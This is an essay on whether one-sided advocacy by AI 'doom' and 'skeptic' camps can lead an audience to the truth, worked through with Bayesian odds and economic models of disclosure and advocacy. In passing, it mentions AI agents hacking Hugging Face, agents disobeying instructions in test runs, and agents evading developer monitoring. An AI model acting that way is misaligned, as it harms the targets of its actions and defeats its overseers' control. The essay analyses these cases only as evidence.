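# Adversarial advocacy as a route to truth about AI risk

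## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial advocacy is a way of settling a disputed question in which each side argues only its own case and somebody else decides. English and American courts work this way. Much of the public argument about whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe also works this way, though nobody planned it. A reader who follows that argument has probably met one strong case that AI will kill everyone and one strong case that this is fantasy. Both were one-sided cases, meaning they included only the evidence and arguments favouring one conclusion. The people who made them were, at least roughly, advocates, meaning people who argue for a fixed conclusion and gain when the audience moves towards it. The audience is whoever hears the cases and forms a judgement, whether a jury, a legislator or an individual reader.

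Probability theory offers a reader of both camps' arguments a better way to reach a conclusion than splitting the difference or dismissing both cases as partisan, though only under conditions that the AI dispute may not meet. Splitting the difference lets either camp move the midpoint its way by exaggerating, while dismissing both cases ignores whatever was true in them.

### The two camps

The doom camp argues that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to dominate policy. Its best-known organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Both also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's position, which calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers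 build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. In October 2026 a podcast host asked Soares whether he saw a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and he answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", as reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the doomsday scenario *AI 2027*, is less pessimistic. His estimates of the chance that AI extinguishes humanity range from one in five to one in three, according to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

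The skeptic camp holds that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or that the case for it is weak. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the body of that article, the "zero concerns" of the title are about recent incidents with rogue AI agents. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Rejecting these scenarios doesn't make the skeptics complacent about AI in general. Marcus thinks that many of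 its risks are real and that it already does harm, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually.

Pinker wrote his letter to turn down a public debate that Alexander had proposed, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander conceded the point in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), and the two went on arguing in print. Although both agree that a public debate is a bad way to find the truth, their readers still face opposing advocacy.

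Plenty of people belong to neither camp. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an existential threat, which puts them near the skeptics, but in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) they contrast their view of AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, with both utopian and dystopian visions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, so the exact shares are doubtful, but mixed views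 are clearly not rare.

People on all sides cite their p(doom), the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports published figures from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. But the event and the time span change from speaker to speaker. Soares was talking about everyone being gone within a decade. MIRI's "expected outcome" depends on someone first building superintelligence with roughly today's techniques. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also says 50%, but according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), his figure is the chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers used another event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate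 Plot* (2026) that over half of the respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. One person could give 40% to disempowerment and 8% to extinction without contradiction, so two speakers who give those figures may not disagree.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose the event and the date are fixed. The simplest way to combine two cases is to work in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio measures the force of a piece of evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes the evidence worthless for the purpose. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

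new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 9 that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is a probability of 10%. Let everything in the doom case together have a likelihood ratio of 6, and everything in the skeptic case a ratio of 1/3. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| What the reader has heard | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither case | 1 to 9 | 10% |
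| The doom case only | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The skeptic case only | 1 to 27 | about 4% |
| Both cases | 2 to 9 | about 18% |

The order makes no difference, since 6 × 1/3 and 1/3 × 6 are both 2. If two friends begin with the same opinion and each hear a different case, their estimates end up about a factor of ten apart. Once they swap cases, they agree at 18%. Two one-sided advocates lead a fair-minded audience to the right answer if their cases together contain all the evidence and the audience gives each part its proper weight.

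Both conditions are hard to meet. Hearing both sides doesn't correct for a consideration that neither advocate raised, perhaps because neither knew of it. If the missing consideration has a likelihood ratio of 4, the right answer was 47%. If the ratio is 1/4, the right answer was about 5%.

Such gaps are common in the AI dispute, at least in the sense of unstated steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used an ensemble of language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on a long-running interview podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions extracted, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left value judgements and definitions unstated in about two cases out of five, presumably because they found them too obvious to mention.

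Misweighing does as much damage. A reader who overrates the doom case, taking its ratio to be 12 instead of 6, ends at 31% after hearing both sides. Repetition can do more damage. If two doom advocates make the same argument in different words and the reader multiplies by 6 each time, the probability rises to 80%, when it should have stayed at 40% because the second speech added nothing. Each new ratio must measure only what the evidence adds to what the reader has already heard, which is hard to keep track of when everyone in a debate borrows arguments from everyone else.

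A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting probability. If the two cases together double the odds, a reader who weighs them perfectly will move from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%. The advocates can argue about where to begin, and in the AI dispute they do, but hearing both of them will not by itself make such readers agree.

Two people can agree on a fact and still differ widely on its weight as evidence. For example, Soares and LeCun both accept that a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Gioino reports that Soares thinks the incident publicly demonstrated parts of his argument. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what their operators had asked and that the containment was "leaky and horribly designed". On LeCun's account, careless engineers would produce such an incident whether or not AI is going to kill anyone, so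 the likelihood ratio is close to 1, whereas Soares's account puts it well above 1.

### Two legal procedures, and Mill's listener

Legal systems have two standard designs for getting the truth out of interested parties. In adversarial procedure, the opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a passive judge or a jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an investigator the judge appoints, gathers the evidence. English adversarial procedure relies heavily on cross-examination. Thomas (2023) explains in *Which is better* that an advocate traditionally had to put their own case to the other side's witness, and could not later ask the court to disbelieve evidence they had failed to challenge. In France, which uses inquisitorial procedure, a prosecutor with judicial status supervises most investigations before trial. Lawyers still dispute which design finds the truth more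 often, and the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole have given a formal reason why two partisans may uncover more information than one neutral investigator would.

The public dispute about AI resembles the adversarial design of a courtroom, but nobody presides over it, and no rule requires either camp to answer the other's best point or lose the right to deny it. Alexander went through all four arguments in Pinker's letter in order, but no rule prevented him from addressing only two.

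The classic argument for hearing opposed advocates comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought mathematics was unusual because all the argument is on one side. On any subject where opinions can differ, he held, truth depends on "a balance to be struck between two sets of conflicting reasons", and in morals and politics three-quarters of the case for an opinion consists of refuting what seems to favour its rivals. Someone who knows only their own side therefore has no ground for preferring it, even if it happens to be right, and the rational course is to suspend judgement.

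Mill went further, arguing that people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as hard and as sincerely as they can. Those who hear the arguments only from their own teachers, along with refutations, never feel the full difficulty that the true view has to overcome. By this standard, a reader who knows the doom case only from Marcus's review of Yudkowsky and Soares, or the skeptic case only from Alexander's rebuttals, has not yet heard both sides.

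Mill anticipated the reply that ordinary people can leave objections to experts, so long as someone is able to answer them all. He asked how anyone could know an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show that it was not. His point seems right, and it applies with some force to a subject as technical as AI. But he was explaining what it takes to understand an opinion properly, and the listener he described attends "equally and impartially to both sides". He did not claim that a real audience, with favourites and limited time, would weigh the two sides correctly. His advocates also believe what they argue, whereas barristers may argue for whichever side hires them. Most of the prominent people in the debate over AI risk appear to believe what they say, so in this respect the dispute is closer to Mill's ideal than a trial is.

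### Why a forecast is harder than a trial

A criminal court rules on something that has already happened and usually left traces. Its verdict can be wrong, but a later confession or laboratory test may expose the error, and over many cases lawyers learn which kinds of evidence mislead. A forecast of an AI catastrophe can't be corrected in these ways in time to be useful, and if the doom camp is right, nobody will be left to record the outcome.

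Survival, on the other hand, is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts of extinction. If humanity is still here in 2036, a forecaster who had put extinction within the decade at 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and one who had said 50% will have given it a 50% chance, so survival favours the first by a factor of about 2. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the figure at "more than 10%" in a post quoted by Marcus. Against a forecaster who had said 10%, the factor is only 1.1. A forecast without a date is even harder to refute, and Pinker complains that Alexander has not given one.

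Nearer-term predictions can be checked, and both sides say they want this. Pinker would rather see bets on verifiable predictions than on an audience's votes. Alexander holds it against Pinker that he doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as botching simple addition, which the next generation overcame. This is fair evidence about how far to trust Pinker on the growth of AI abilities, but that growth is only part of the question. Marcus, for example, grants that machines will probably become superintelligent and still thinks the extinction story fails.

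The rest is mostly argument. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable in the long run. The two men agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as they have with past technologies, while Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance. Neither man is hiding a document that would settle this, and a judge who could seize all their files would learn little that helped. A court can still decide a case when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, because the burden of proof determines which side loses. The two camps have no agreed rule of that kind.

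Soares and Marcus disagree about what would count as a gap in the argument. Soares compares his confidence to that of someone watching an amateur play chess against Magnus Carlsen, sure of the result but not of which piece will deliver checkmate. If the comparison holds, his inability to say exactly how an AI would kill everyone barely weakens his case. Marcus treats the same inability as a central weakness. He says he has never seen anyone from the doom camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting humanity gone to annihilating it. An audience that has heard both men in full must still decide how much the missing explanation matters.

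## What an audience can infer from what each side shows and withholds

When Marcus complains that nobody in the doom camp has explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone, he is in effect arguing that if a good explanation existed, somebody would have given it by now. Economists have worked out when such arguments from silence are sound. Their models are mostly about salesmen, company managers and litigants, and most assume verifiable evidence, such as a test that anyone can rerun. An advocate can withhold this kind of evidence but can't fake it, because the audience can check it once it is shown.

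What an audience infers depends a lot on how sophisticated it is. A naive audience treats whatever it sees as if nobody had selected it, while a sophisticated one asks why the advocate showed it this and not something else.

### One advocate and a sophisticated audience

Suppose a skeptic owns a study that, read in full, would justify putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Before anyone reads it, these five estimates are equally likely. The audience knows the study exists but can't force the skeptic to publish it, and the skeptic wants the audience's estimate to be as low as possible.

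If silence meant nothing, the audience's estimate would stay at the average, 50%. But a skeptic whose study pointed to 10% or 30% would publish it, so silence leaves only 50%, 70% and 90%, which average 70%. A skeptic with the 50% study would then also do better by publishing, which leaves an average of 80% for silence. At that point a skeptic with the 70% study would publish too. The audience ends up reading silence as 90%, the worst case, and a skeptic with the 90% study gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this unravelling.

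Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who earns a commission and knows any number of facts about a product. The salesman may be vague but may not lie. Since he can always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, and an opinion that is never too low can be right on average only if it is never too high either. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

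The proof works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. As Milgrom points out, the buyer can in effect verify that the salesman has reported everything he knows.

He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman presents as many of the most favourable ones as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact presented. This rule is also sensible for reading a book by either camp. If an author had room for ten arguments and the tenth is feeble, the eleventh was probably no better. The rule works only if the reader has some idea of how many items the author had to choose from, because five alarming transcripts picked from ten conversations with a chatbot mean much more than five picked from ten thousand.

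### Two opposed advocates and a naive audience

Most audiences are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated audience that knows the relevant variables and what the advocates want may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed audience, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

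The reader from the previous section, who started at odds of 1 to 9, can serve as the naive audience. Suppose both sides have the same four independent documents, with likelihood ratios of 3, 2, 1/2 and 2/3. The reader multiplies the ratios of the documents shown and infers nothing from any that are withheld. The four ratios multiply to 2, so the right answer is odds of 2 to 9, or 18%.

Suppose the doom camp publishes only its strongest document and the skeptic camp publishes nothing. The reader's odds move to 3 to 9, or 25%. That is too high, and the skeptic camp can bring it down to 18% by publishing the whole file. Now suppose the skeptic camp has published both of its favourable documents and the doom camp only one. The reader is back at 10%, which is too low, so the doom camp has a reason to publish everything. Whenever the estimate differs from 18%, one camp wants to correct it and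 can, so the reader gets to the right answer without having to understand anyone's motives.

Each assumption in this argument matters:

- The evidence must be verifiable. If the doom camp could forge a fifth document with a ratio of 5, publishing the genuine file would no longer bring the reader back to 18%.
- The advocates must be informed. If nobody in the skeptic camp knew of the document with a ratio of 1/2, the reader would finish at 31%. In this example it would be enough for each camp to hold the documents that help it, since those are the ones it would publish.
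- The advocates' interests must be opposed over every wrong conclusion the reader might reach. Imagine another document, showing that experts of all persuasions are dismal at forecasting new technology. It might lead the reader to stop listening to either camp, and if both value being heard, both may leave it in the drawer.

Naivety in this model means being credulous about selection, and it doesn't extend to being bad at judging evidence.

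### When nobody knows who holds the evidence

The argument so far assumes the audience knows that the evidence exists. In practice, an advocate who stays silent may have no evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. By the unravelling argument, investors should assume the worst of managers who stay silent, which should force them to disclose. According to the summary by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Dye's answer is that an expert with bad news can feign ignorance if there is some chance that the expert really is ignorant. Advocates in this position reveal the evidence that helps them and conceal the rest, which Kartik, Lee and Suen call a "sanitization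 strategy", a term they take from the economist Hyun Song Shin.

Suppose a safety test is equally likely to come out good or bad. There is a 0.6 probability that the skeptic camp has run it, and the camp would publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If the test would come out bad, the camp is certain to be silent. If it would come out good, the camp is silent only if it never ran the test, which has probability 0.4. Silence is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as likely if the result is bad, so the odds of a bad result go from even to 2.5 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 71%.

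Now suppose a doom camp also has a 0.6 chance of knowing the result, would publish only a bad one, and is silent too.

| Who might have published | Chance of silence if the result is bad | Chance of silence if it is good | Probability of "bad" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic camp only | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| Doom camp only | 40% | 100% | 29% |
| Both camps | 40% | 40% | 50% |

In the last row, the skeptic camp keeps quiet about a bad result whatever it knows, so general silence about a bad result tells the audience only that the doom camp lacks it. For a good result, the roles are reversed. It makes no difference whether the camps learn the result independently or always learn it together. The odds after both are silent are:

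odds of "bad" = old odds × (1 − doom camp's chance of knowing) / (1 − skeptic camp's chance of knowing)

If the two sides are equally likely to hold the evidence, silence leaves the observer's starting estimate unchanged, however high or low that likelihood is. The model in *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) has the same property for results of any kind. If one side is more likely to hold the evidence, silence counts against that side. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses contests like these to argue for placing the burden of proof with care.

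A second camp still helps when silence is uninformative, because it makes silence rarer. The audience hears nothing 70% of the time with the skeptic camp alone, but only 40% of the time with both camps.

When findings vary by degree, uncertainty about whether the skeptic has a study stops the unravelling partway. In the earlier example with five possible findings, suppose the skeptic has the study only with probability 0.6. The skeptic now publishes a finding of 10%, 30% or 50% and hides 70% or 90%. If the skeptic publishes nothing, the audience estimates about 61%, averaging over skeptics who have no study and skeptics who are hiding one. A skeptic who hides a 90% finding therefore leaves the audience with an estimate about 29 points too low. This harms skeptics who have no study, because the audience suspects them too.

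The camps choose these chances of knowing, since somebody has to pay for the test. Kartik and colleagues found that adding another biased expert, even one with the opposite bias, can leave the audience worse off because each expert then invests less in finding things out. The test example illustrates why. The skeptic camp benefits from having a good result only because silence would look bad. If it is the only camp, a good result moves the audience's estimate from 71% to zero. If an equally able doom camp would have exposed a bad result, silence from both camps leaves the estimate at 50%, so a good result lowers it by only 50 points.

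The ability to hide results also affects what people try. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an agent who can choose a safe project worth 4 or a gamble that pays 0 or 6 with equal chance, and who cares only about what observers think the project is worth. If observers expect the safe project, the agent does better by secretly gambling, then publicising a 6 and saying nothing about a 0. Observers anticipate this. When the agent has at most an even chance of holding proof of the outcome, the agent chooses the gamble, whose average value is only 3, and observers value it accordingly. A rival who is more likely than the agent to have the proof makes the agent too cautious, while an equally well-informed rival removes the distortion. An AI developer who could publicise a success and hide a failure would face the same temptation to gamble.

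Questioning people to expose a result they may be concealing can backfire. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a cross-examiner who tries to persuade a court that the other side has withheld something. They find that without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes judgments worse.

### A naive audience that counts

The set of documents was fixed in the four-document example, but in many disputes the advocates can keep producing evidence for as long as they are willing to pay for it. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, studied a jury in such a dispute that is biased from the start and treats the evidence as a random sample. They found that the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence.

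*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a model in which each piece of evidence is like the toss of a coin. Both litigants know the coin's true rate of heads, p, but the jury doesn't. In one possible AI version, an agent disobeys its instructions in a share p of test runs. Each run costs c, whoever pays for it. The doom camp publishes only the runs in which the agent disobeyed (heads), and the skeptic camp publishes only those in which it obeyed (tails). The audience counts H heads and T tails and estimates the rate as H/(H + T). Moving that estimate from 0 to 1 is worth 1 to the doom camp, and moving it from 1 to 0 is worth 1 to the skeptic camp.

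The true rate gets into the audience's count through the price of evidence. The doom camp needs 1/p runs on average to find one disobedient run, so a head costs it c/p. A tail costs the skeptic camp c/(1 − p). One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H + T)², and one more tail lowers it by about H/(H + T)². Each camp goes on until the next item is worth just what it costs:

doom camp: T/(H + T)² = c/p

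skeptic camp: H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so H/(H + T) = p and the naive audience's estimate is exactly right. Substituting this into either equation gives the total number of items, H + T = p(1 − p)/c.

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.002, the two camps together publish 80 results, made up of 16 heads (disobedient runs) and 64 tails. A head costs an average of 0.01 to find, and a tail 0.0025. Each camp did 80 runs. The doom camp published about 16 heads and discarded about 64 tails, while the skeptic camp published 64 tails and discarded 16 heads. Each camp discarded about as many results as the other published, and of the same kind, so the audience sees what an honest investigator would have reported after 80 runs. If the audience had heard only from the doom camp, it would have seen 16 disobedient runs out of 16.

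A biased audience behaves as if it had seen some tosses before the argument began (in statistical terms, it has a beta prior). Someone who arrives with 8 imaginary heads and 2 imaginary tails starts at an estimate of 80%. Imaginary tosses count the same as real ones in the two equations, so the camps still stop when the totals, including the imaginary tosses, reach 16 and 64, and only the number each camp has to supply changes.

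| Prior heads and tails | Starting estimate | Heads the doom camp supplies | Tails the skeptic camp supplies | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 15 | 63 | 20% |
| 8 and 2 | 80% | 8 | 62 | 20% |
| 2 and 8 | 20% | 14 | 56 | 20% |
| 40 and 10 | 80% | 0 | about 76 | about 32% |

In the first three rows, the camp that the audience already favours does less work, and the audience's bias doesn't change the final estimate. In the last row, the audience holds its opinion so firmly that the doom camp has no reason to produce anything. The skeptic camp continues alone but stops when another tail is no longer worth the effort, which leaves the estimate 12 points too high. Two readers who both start at 80% can therefore end with different estimates, depending on how firmly they hold that opinion.

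The result also assumes that both camps pay the same price per run and that the bias takes the form of imaginary tosses added to the count. *Does jury bias matter?* (Farmer and Pecorino, 2000) considers a jury that instead multiplies the weight of one side's evidence, and that kind of bias persists.

Botelho replaced the naive jury with a court that thinks strategically and can listen to either party, to both, or to its own expert. In the numerical examples in which both parties knew the true rate of defects, the court's final estimate was 17%, 50% or 83% when it started at 20%, 50% or 80% respectively, whatever the true rate was. The set-up explains much of this result, so it counts less against Froeb and Kobayashi than it first appears to. No party could sample more than two items, and the court could verify how many items a party had drawn but not whether they were defective. Reporting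 two defective items out of two therefore cost the same whether defects were rare or common, so the parties' choices did not depend on the true rate.

### When advocates can stretch the truth

Real advocates can often exaggerate, at some risk to their reputations. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two opposed advocates who know all the facts and can misreport them, with a penalty that grows with the size of the misrepresentation. The audience then picks one of two options. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the audience still learns everything, but Vaccari shows that these depend on the audience reacting implausibly to unexpected reports.

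In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each advocate sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and how much the audience learns depends on how strongly the facts favor one side. For illustration, suppose the strength of the case for strict regulation of AI is measured from −10 to 10, with regulation justified above zero. Suppose also that the two sides are evenly matched, so the audience sides with whoever makes the more extreme report, and that a misstatement of more than 5 points harms an advocate more than winning helps. If the truth is 8 and the doom camp reports it honestly, the skeptic camp would have to claim something below −8 to win. That would be a misstatement of over 16 points, so it doesn't try. If the truth is 1, a claim of −1.5 would beat an honest report and misstate the truth by only 2.5 points, so the doom camp can't rely on honesty and has reason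 to exaggerate as well. Opposed advocates are therefore least reliable on close questions, where the audience most needs help.

Competition seems to restrain exaggeration somewhat. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. In a related model, Emons and Fluet (2009) let the parties choose whether to testify, and the two never testify together. One testifies if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Silence from both parties therefore suggests that the arbiter's expectation was about right.

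### Which parts of the AI dispute fit the models

Published evaluations and public incidents come closest to verifiable evidence. Other researchers can rerun a published test if they have access to the same model, and an attack on another company's systems leaves traces that the victim can examine. The argument from opposed interests works fairly well here. If a doom advocate describes an incident and leaves out that the engineers had set up the containment badly, a skeptic has good reason to mention it, as LeCun did after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Checking settles what happened, but Soares and LeCun still disagree about how much weight it deserves. In the formal models, the audience is assumed to judge that weight correctly.

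Outsiders can't check unpublished laboratory results and often can't tell whether they exist. Neither MIRI nor an academic skeptic can be expected to know what is in a company's files, so the condition that both advocates are informed fails. The company doesn't clearly belong to either side, since it may want its product to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators. An audience can still draw conclusions from a company's silence, but their strength depends on how likely the company is to have run the test. If companies published every good result and hid every bad one, silence about a test that 95% of them run would raise the probability of a bad result from 50% to 95%, while silence about a test that 10% run would raise it only to 53%. Innocent reasons for secrecy weaken the inference further. If companies also withheld half of their good results, silence about the more common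 test would raise the probability only to 66%. Silence from the doom camp doesn't reduce the suspicion, because outsiders would be silent whatever the result was.

The coin-tossing model suits test runs, where an AI system either misbehaves or doesn't and anyone with access can repeat the test. But at best, the audience can use it to learn how often the system misbehaves in those tests. The two camps can't sample catastrophes and non-catastrophes from a set of comparable worlds, so the audience needs a further argument to get from the measured rate to a p(doom).

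The model works because misleading evidence from coin tosses is hard to produce, since unrepresentative results are rare. This doesn't hold for arguments. A vivid scenario in which AI kills everyone takes about as much effort to write whether the danger is large or small, and so does an essay on why people have always panicked about new machines. An audience that counted scenarios and essays would therefore learn more about how many people were writing than about the risk.

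Forecasts are poor evidence of this kind too, since nobody can verify a p(doom) in advance, even a sincere one. In Vaccari's model, the penalty for misreporting limits exaggeration, but that penalty is small for a forecaster whose prediction has no date or concerns extinction.

A thought experiment, such as Soares's comparison with a game against Magnus Carlsen, is already public in full, so disclosure can't settle whether the comparison is apt. But the comparison bears on Marcus's argument from silence. Let q be the chance that, if the doom camp is right, somebody could already explain convincingly how the catastrophe would unfold. On the assumption, generous to Marcus, that nobody could do so if the doom camp is wrong, the missing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 − q. A reader who starts with a 10% credence that the doom camp is right should drop to about 2% if they think q is 0.8,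 but only to about 9% if they think q is 0.1. The chess comparison is an argument for a low q, and Marcus's complaint has force only if q is fairly high. The same reasoning applies to skeptics who can't say how engineers would keep control of a superintelligence. The more likely it is that they could already describe a solution if there were one, the more their silence should count against them.

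## Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

An audience can only weigh evidence that someone has found. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to motivate people to search for evidence when their pay can depend only on the decision that follows. They concluded that two partisans, each searching for one side, will complete a search that a single neutral investigator tends to leave unfinished.

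An early version of the argument appears in Tirole's lecture *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993). Tirole was puzzled that governments contain so many partisans, and pointed out that no ministry has the job of promoting the general good. The labour ministry defends wage earners and the environment ministry defends the environment, much as a defence lawyer argues for the client and keeps quiet about anything damaging.

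### The lone investigator stops early

Suppose a legislature can impose strict new limits on AI (decision A), remove the existing ones (decision B), or keep the status quo. One piece of evidence might turn up for each side. The evidence for A might be a demonstration that AI agents can evade their developers' monitoring, and the evidence for B a demonstration that a cheap improvement to the monitoring reliably catches them. Searching for either piece takes effort K, which nobody else can observe, and succeeds with probability x. The legislature chooses A if it sees only the evidence for A, B if it sees only the evidence for B, and the status quo if it sees both or neither.

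The investigator's pay depends on the decision because a contract can't easily describe evidence that nobody has found yet, whereas anyone can check what the legislature decided. Tirole gives the example of a plaintiff's lawyer, whose fee depends on winning and on the damages, not on the information the lawyer uncovers.

Let the investigator earn a fee w for decision A or B and nothing for the status quo. (Paying for the status quo would reward an investigator who stayed at home.) If x is 0.3 and the investigator makes both searches, the possible results are these:

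| Evidence found | Probability | Decision | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A only | 21% | A | w |
| For B only | 21% | B | w |
| For both | 9% | Status quo | 0 |
| For neither | 49% | Status quo | 0 |

An investigator who succeeds twice therefore earns the same as one who fails twice. This weakens the reason for a second search, as the expected earnings show:

one search: xw − K

both searches: 2x(1 − x)w − 2K

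The second search is worth making if the second line is at least as large as the first. That requires x(1 − 2x)w to be at least K, so the smallest fee that works is

w = K/[x(1 − 2x)]

The investigator gains a fee from the second search if it succeeds after the first has failed, which has probability x(1 − x), and loses one if both succeed, which has probability x². The second search therefore changes the probability of a fee by x(1 − 2x).

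With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the fee has to be 8.33. The investigator collects it 42% of the time, so the expected payment is 3.5 for work that costs 2. Economists call the extra 1.5 a rent. Once x reaches 1/2, the second search is at least as likely to lose the investigator a fee as to earn one, so no fee is large enough to motivate it. Paying more for one decision than for the other doesn't help, because a bigger fee for A gives the investigator more to lose by finding evidence for B.

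This calculation assumes the investigator commits to both searches before seeing any results. An investigator who has already found the evidence for A has earned the fee and would only risk losing it by searching again, however small x is.

### Splitting the work

Now let two people divide the task. The advocate for A earns a fee only if the legislature chooses A, and the advocate for B only if it chooses B. If both search, each wins when their own search succeeds and the other fails, so each searches if x(1 − x)w is at least K:

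w = K/[x(1 − x)]

With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the fee is 4.76 and each advocate collects it 21% of the time. Their expected payments add up to exactly 2, the cost of the work. The saving grows as evidence becomes easier to find:

| Chance of finding evidence (x) | Lone investigator's fee | Lone investigator's expected pay | Each advocate's fee | Two advocates' expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.25 | 11.1 | 2 |
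| 0.3 | 8.33 | 3.5 | 4.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 6 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 22.2 | 11 | 4.04 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No fee works | – | 4 | 2 |

Neither advocate needs to believe in their side. The arithmetic would be the same if the legislature tossed a coin to decide who searches on behalf of which side.

In a laboratory experiment, people responded to the conflict roughly as the theory predicts. Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, gave subjects two tasks in which effort on one lowered the chance of success on the other. Subjects who had both tasks worked on both significantly less often than pairs of subjects who had one task each.

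The advantage of advocates depends on the rule that pay is based on the decision. If the legislature could pay directly for evidence, it could offer one investigator K/x, or 3.33, per piece. The investigator would make both searches for an expected payment of 2, and a second person would add nothing. Tirole admitted that he was overstating the case for decision-based rewards, because people close to a decision often remember both who won and who argued well.

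### What each arrangement hides

Dewatripont and Tirole see a second benefit in advocates' strong incentives to appeal against abusive decisions. If an official ignores good evidence for A, the advocate for A loses a fee and so has a strong reason to complain. A neutral investigator may have no such stake.

The drawback of advocacy is that advocates manipulate and garble information. In the simple model, advocates never come across evidence for the other side, but in practice they often do. Tirole's examples are an environment ministry that discovers how expensive pollution is to curb and an energy ministry that discovers how expensive nuclear power will be. Neither has any reason to publish what it found. The status quo may then survive because one camp is hiding the decisive evidence and the other has failed to find it, a result Tirole calls "immobility".

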